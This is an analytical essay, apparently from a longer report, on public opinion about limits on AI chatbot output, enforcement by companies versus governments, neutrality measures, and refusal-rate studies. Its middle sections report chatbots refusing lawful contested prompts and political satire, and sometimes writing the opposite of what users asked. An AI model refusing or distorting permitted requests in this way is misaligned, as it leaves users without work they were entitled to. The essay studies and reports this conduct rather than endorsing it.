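Public support for rules about truth may depend more on who is in power than support for safety rules does. Democrats' support for government restrictions on false information fell under Trump, but in June 2026 most of them still wanted his administration to set safety standards for advanced AI. The two polls covered very different things, but the difference makes sense because a president who decides what counts as false can use that power against critics. That is much harder to do with a test of whether a model helps people build weapons.

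### What Americans think the First Amendment covers

People who believe the Constitution forbids companies to restrict speech may see a chatbot's refusal as a violation of their rights. In *Free Speech Online*, a brief from Florida State University, Goldberg (2026) collects surveys on how common this belief is. The Annenberg Civics Knowledge Survey asked whether the First Amendment means that Facebook must let all Americans express themselves freely on its pages. The share who correctly said no rose slightly between 2021 and 2023 but stayed below half.

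A 2021 Knight Foundation survey asked four questions about whether the First Amendment stops private companies or individuals from punishing offensive speech. Only 57% of people answered at least three correctly. People who answered more questions correctly were much less likely to want to extend constitutional protection to social media. This was true among both Democrats and Republicans, and it remained true after Goldberg adjusted for age, education, income and other characteristics.

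Learning the law may lead people to accept company rules. But people who think Facebook ought to respect free speech may assume for that reason that the law already requires it, and correcting them wouldn't necessarily change what they want.

In a 2025 YouGov survey, 65% of Americans agreed that free speech doesn't oblige social media companies to amplify everyone's views, up from 59% in 2022. Among Republicans, the share rose from 49% to 60%. But 48% of Americans also agreed that the internet should be an uncensored "free-speech zone", while 29% disagreed. Someone can hold both views if they think a platform may decline to promote a post but shouldn't delete it. That distinction doesn't apply when a chatbot refuses to write something, because there is no text to promote or delete.

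### Where fear of censorship leads

Two people who fear censorship equally can want opposite rules, depending on whom they expect to do the censoring.

People who fear the state tend to prefer that companies enforce limits on AI output, since a government can fine or prosecute a user, while a company that refuses a request only leaves her without an answer. Pew's 2025 results fit this, as more Americans wanted companies to restrict false information than wanted the government to do so. The lead for companies was 15 points among Democrats but only 4 among Republicans, perhaps because Republicans also distrust the companies.

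Choosing companies to enforce AI rules may not keep governments out, as Google's restrictions on what Gemini could say about Narendra Modi suggest. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that models refusing political criticism may spread some governments' restrictions to users of many products around the world. A user in Canada, for example, could be refused an answer because of another country's law.

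Fear of companies can lead people to want government limits on them. The Texas and Florida laws on social media took this approach, and Brown imagines a government ordering AI companies to make their chatbots present diverse viewpoints on politics. People who think the First Amendment binds companies may see such a law as enforcing an existing right. But an official or a judge would have to decide which viewpoints to include, and if officials left out their critics, the law would become a form of state censorship.

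People who distrust both companies and governments may prefer no rules. *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities*, from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, attributes Republicans' lower support for restrictions to distrust of government regulation and a belief that major technology companies favor liberals. In 2025, 57% of Republicans wanted an uncensored internet, compared with 41% of Democrats. But few people anywhere accept political deepfakes, so many who reject rules in general might still support rules against them.

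*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germans and Americans, predicted that strong supporters of free speech would object more to moderating AI output for fairness than for accuracy or safety.

In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board asks AI companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. This would help users decide whether to blame a company or a government for a refusal.

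## Which limits keep support whoever enforces them

Alignment targets such as accuracy, safety and political neutrality differ in how many people want them and how easily opponents can call them censorship. Some are therefore more likely than others to survive a change of government or enforcer.

### Four targets in two countries

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 through online panels, with quotas for age and gender in both countries. Respondents rated how important each of four targets was to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

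| Target | What respondents read, in short | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The service consistently gives accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | Measures stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Bias mitigation | Efforts to find and reduce bias, so that different groups get fair treatment | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting an ideal society | The AI encourages positive values and paints an aspirational picture of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

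Americans put accuracy first and Germans put safety first. Promoting an ideal society came last in both countries, only about half a point above the middle of the scale. Bias mitigation did better than its political reputation suggests. Americans rated it almost as highly as safety, though Germans rated it about half a point lower. Americans' ratings of accuracy varied less than their ratings of any other goal.

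All four descriptions sound attractive, and none mentions a drawback. Someone who rates both accuracy and safety a 6 hasn't said whether a chatbot should answer truthfully when a user asks how a poison works.

The question was also about choosing a product, so the ratings could overstate or understate support for rules that bind everyone. A father might choose a strict chatbot for his children and still oppose a law that made every chatbot strict. A woman might not care whether her own image generator blocks sexual deepfakes but badly want the law to stop her colleague's from making them.

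Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, and bias mitigation about a third of a point higher. Supporters of the Democrats in the US and of the Greens in Germany rated all four targets higher than other respondents did, including accuracy, which seems the least political of them.

### Why supporters of free speech wanted more limits

Stronger supporters of free speech rated bias mitigation higher, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected them to be especially wary of it. Each extra point of support for free speech, on a seven-point scale, went with a rating 0.18 points higher for accuracy, 0.08 higher for safety and 0.06 higher for bias mitigation. For promoting an ideal society the difference was 0.04, which could be chance. The links were stronger in Germany than in the US.

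Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech. That would fit the 33-country survey, in which people who tolerated offensive statements by humans often rejected such statements from AI. But two other explanations for this difference are more ordinary.

One possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce small positive links across all items. The difference between 0.06 and 0.04 is too small to mean much, so this habit could explain most of the result for safety and bias mitigation. It explains the larger figure for accuracy less well.

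The other is that choosing a strict product restricts nobody else. A firm believer in free speech can want a careful chatbot for herself because her neighbor can still pick a different one. If so, we can infer little from her high rating for safety about how she would react if the government imposed the same filter on both of them.

### What chatbots refuse now

Companies have loosened some of their limits since that survey. In the tests that FIRE reported, chatbots refused fewer contested but lawful prompts in 2025 than in 2024. In a newer test, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent the same 64 prompts to eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. Of these prompts, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position, for example that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting a position. The researchers counted an answer that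 contradicted the request as a refusal, but not one that complied and added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | All prompts, same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
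| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The eight models refused about 17% of prompts on average. For the three companies with earlier results, the average refusal rate fell from 49% to about 19%, though the comparison is inexact because the researchers used more prompts the second time. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and all of those refusals were on topics sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or Taiwan. The American and French models explained any position but sometimes refused to help spread it.

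A count of refusals can miss limits that lead a model to write something other than what the user asked for. When Princeton researchers asked models for social media posts against a given viewpoint, some models wrote a post in favor of it 22% of the time, according to The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025).

The Oversight Board ran the latest large test in March 2026, on ten models. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places, and repeated each request five times. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can criticize the authorities freely, such as Chile and the UK, and 34% of those about places that punish critics, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

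Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter, whether the requests were about permissive or restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 0% and 30%. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. It couldn't tell whether the cause was training data, deliberate choices by the companies or something in between.

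Training data could produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a separate study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. A government that fills the internet with its own version of events can therefore affect how accurate a chatbot is abroad, even if the chatbot's developers aim only for accuracy.

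The Board also asked for material that satirized or justified violence against leaders. The models refused more than nine in ten of those requests, whichever country they concerned. Companies thus seem to treat violence and controversial opinions as separate safety issues. They have stayed strict on violence but become much more relaxed about controversial opinions. The survey's description of safety, "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", clearly covers violence. Whether it covers a Facebook post against reparations for slavery depends on what each respondent thought "harmful" meant.

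These figures also show how quickly a company's limits can change. Anthropic's acceptance rate doubled in about eighteen months without any new law or vote. Users had no say in the change, whether they preferred the old limits or the new ones.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has made political neutrality an official goal for AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order Donald Trump issued in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful, put historical accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

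The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the images it made. The developers had apparently tried to correct for bias, and the result was inaccurate. Bias and inaccuracy are both targets in the survey, so a user who had rated both highly would have had to choose which mattered more.

The order is a fairly mild rule on AI output. It covers only what agencies buy, and it directs the government to be "hesitant" about regulating models on the private market. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), their specifications or their test results. A company could therefore keep a contested judgment in its model if it published that judgment. But a vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model,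 and few companies will want to maintain separate versions with different political leanings for the government and for everyone else. The order could change what private users see even though it doesn't apply to them.

Its definition of neutrality is less mild, since the only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A model that presents systemic racism as one contested explanation among several might pass, but the order doesn't specify what separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, complains in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration offers no guidance on how to measure ideological bias or avoid censorship.

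A future president could keep the wording of the two principles but name a different ideology, reversing the rule's meaning. This is a prediction, since no president of the other party has yet had the chance to do so.

Some of Trump's supporters have gone further than the order. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers a legal campaign over chatbots that ranked Trump last among recent presidents. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that the companies were on solid legal ground, citing *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association because of its politics. FIRE objects to the whole approach, arguing that free expression "shouldn't rise and fall with the party in power". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*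 describes growing concern among Democrats as technology companies moved closer to the administration.

### What people accept as neutral

The order assumes that people can recognize a neutral answer. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer tested this by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The models came from eight companies. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of xAI, which advertises its lack of bias. They rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

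When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers better and less biased, and were more willing to use the model again. Hall still calls neutrality "not a panacea". How neutral an answer looks doesn't determine whether it is correct, and a model that never takes sides may quietly favor the status quo.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the idea measurable by defining a neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and to the same degree. They recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they took ten real questions from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected the ordinary answers of five leading models. They also had GPT write one answer from each side's viewpoint and a balanced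 answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the tradeoffs. Participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had produced it.

An approval score of 0.5 means a person neither agrees nor disagrees that they approve of the answer, and 0.75 means they agree. The table shows some of the averages over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side | Gap |
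|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Claude, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The researchers pick the most neutral answer in two steps:

1. They discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. What remains is called the Pareto frontier. Grok's ordinary answers drop out here, because the balanced answers win more approval from both sides.
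2. Among the answers left, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

The balanced answer ranks first on these averages. The first step is necessary because Grok's gap was just as small, and an answer that both sides dislike equally isn't much use to either. A refusal could also treat both sides alike and still fail the test. When the researchers applied the method to each issue separately, the balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20.

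Each side rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than an answer written to please it. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 points out of 100 on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought there was only one side.

This is the best evidence that a political target can satisfy opposing groups at once, but the participants were all American, and the researchers deliberately chose questions about values. Nobody knows whether people would approve of an AI giving each side two paragraphs on whether vaccines cause autism, and for the sake of accuracy it shouldn't. On such questions, a rule requiring balance would work against the target that Americans rated highest.

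People may also approve of balance but choose something else. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one that matched their politics. There was no balanced option, so it is unclear how many would have preferred one, but the result suggests a market for chatbots that agree with their users. Hall sees some merit in that market because no company would be dictating values to everyone, though he worries about echo chambers.

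*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots are worse at talking people out of misconceptions when those people think the chatbot is politically biased. So even a developer who cares only about correcting false beliefs has a reason to look neutral.

### When companies ask the public

Companies have occasionally asked the public what their models should do. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public version, but it decided which statements to keep and how to use the results.

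For *Collective alignment* (2025), a larger exercise, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, to review 5 to 20 conversations each. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

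People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This roughly matches the survey in the US and Germany, in that people agree about how an assistant should behave but disagree about what it should be willing to say.

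There are reasons to be cautious about the 80% figure. If it counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time. The model doing the ranking had learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have favored what people like regardless of what the Spec required. Participants also had to read English, which excludes most of the people whose views on offensive speech differ most from Silicon Valley's.

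Participants also compared the answers without having to weigh one principle against another, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of the exercise. For example, someone who thinks an adult should be able to get erotic fiction from a chatbot didn't have to consider children's safety.

OpenAI kept the final say. Staff turned the disagreements into proposals, partly with the help of an AI system, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected others "based on principle or feasibility". Proposals that touched the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. On this evidence, they give the public influence over the wording of a company's rules but not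 control, which would require that the public could overrule the company, as voters can overrule a legislature.

That difference affects how long a limit lasts. A company that has consulted people can still change its mind later, and those people have no better claim against it than any other customer.

### Do popular rules last longer?

Lundgren and Tallberg claim that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to keep people's trust, secure compliance and "endure politically". If they are right, it should be possible to predict from polls which limits will last.

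They didn't test this. They ran their experiment only once, and it didn't cover what chatbots say. They cite earlier research for the claim, most of it on why people accept or obey rules. But people can obey a rule without supporting it. A driver can obey a speed limit for years and still be glad when a new government abolishes it. They also acknowledge that preferences may change as people gain experience of AI.

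Their own results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. They found that policy in the US, where people clearly preferred safety to innovation, was among the least consistent with public opinion. An unpopular approach had evidently lasted long enough to appear in their study. They could answer that the approach is now under pressure, and the bills before Congress are evidence of that, but none of those bills is law.

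Output rules are a harder test because courts can strike them down however popular they are. Few Americans tolerate political deepfakes, yet a court struck down California's law on them within a year. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools passed almost unanimously, but its future also depends on judges. In the US, a limit on AI output therefore needs both public support and a constitutional defense, and the constitutional defense may matter more.

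Obscurity can also help a rule last, because nobody gains much by repealing a rule that no one is angry about. The "woke AI" order builds on an earlier one, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, that Trump signed in December 2020. The earlier order stayed in force throughout Joe Biden's term, and probably very few voters have ever heard of it.

To test the claim properly, researchers could collect every output rule that American states and European countries have passed since 2019, record how much support each had at the time, and track whether it survived changes of government. They would need to treat laws that courts struck down separately. If popular rules survived new governments more often than similar unpopular ones, that would support Lundgren and Tallberg's claim. Until such a test is done, the claim is a reasonable expectation.

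### Sorting the targets

The table sorts the main targets into three groups. A target is broadly supported if most people on different sides want it and few would call it censorship. It is conditional if support depends on who applies it or how they define it. It is contested if people disagree about whether anyone should pursue it.

| Target | Evidence of support | Exposure to charges of censorship | Rating | What is data and what is inference |
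|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking illegal or dangerous output | Safety: 5.65 in the US, 5.29 in Germany | Low | Broadly supported | Support is data, low exposure is inference |
| Accuracy in a chatbot's own answers | 6.02 and 5.14 | Low for a company, high if officials decide what is false | Broadly supported from companies, conditional from the state | Support is data; the split between enforcers rests on polls about online content in general |
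| Political balance on questions of value | Approval of 0.68 and 0.69 from opposing sides in the US | Depends on who defines balance | Conditional | Approval is data from one country, the effect of a government definition is inference |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 and 4.75 | High in the US | Conditional | Support is data, exposure is inference from the 2025 order |
| Blocking lawful but offensive opinions | Under half in each of 33 countries support AI content that might offend believers | High | Contested | Mostly inference, since the question wasn't about bans |
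| Promoting an ideal society | 4.55 and 4.43 | High | Contested | Support is data, exposure is inference |

The most debatable rating is probably bias mitigation. Americans rated it only a tenth of a point below safety, so on popularity alone it belongs in the top group. But its name already divides the parties, and the federal government now treats some versions of it as a product defect. A developer could keep much of the substance by describing it as accuracy. For example, people who dislike the word "equity" may still want to fix a hiring tool that mistakenly underrates qualified women.

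The word "safety" has the opposite problem, because it covers more than people agree on. A company can defend refusing to make a sexual image of a user's real colleague to almost anyone. If it also cites safety when refusing to write an argument against reparations, people may doubt both refusals. Companies could easily separate the two kinds of refusal in their public policies, which would help users see which limits the law requires and which the company chose.

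Support for an accuracy rule depends more on who enforces it than support for other limits does. People want a chatbot to get things right, and a company that trains it to do so is improving its product. Once an agency can fine the company for false answers, officials have to decide whether the chatbot's account of the president's record is true. In Pew's surveys, Democrats' support for government restrictions on false information online fell after Trump returned to office. If people feel the same way about chatbots, which Pew didn't ask, a legal duty of accuracy would be most likely to keep public support where officials have the least to gain from the answer, such as drug doses or the date of an election.
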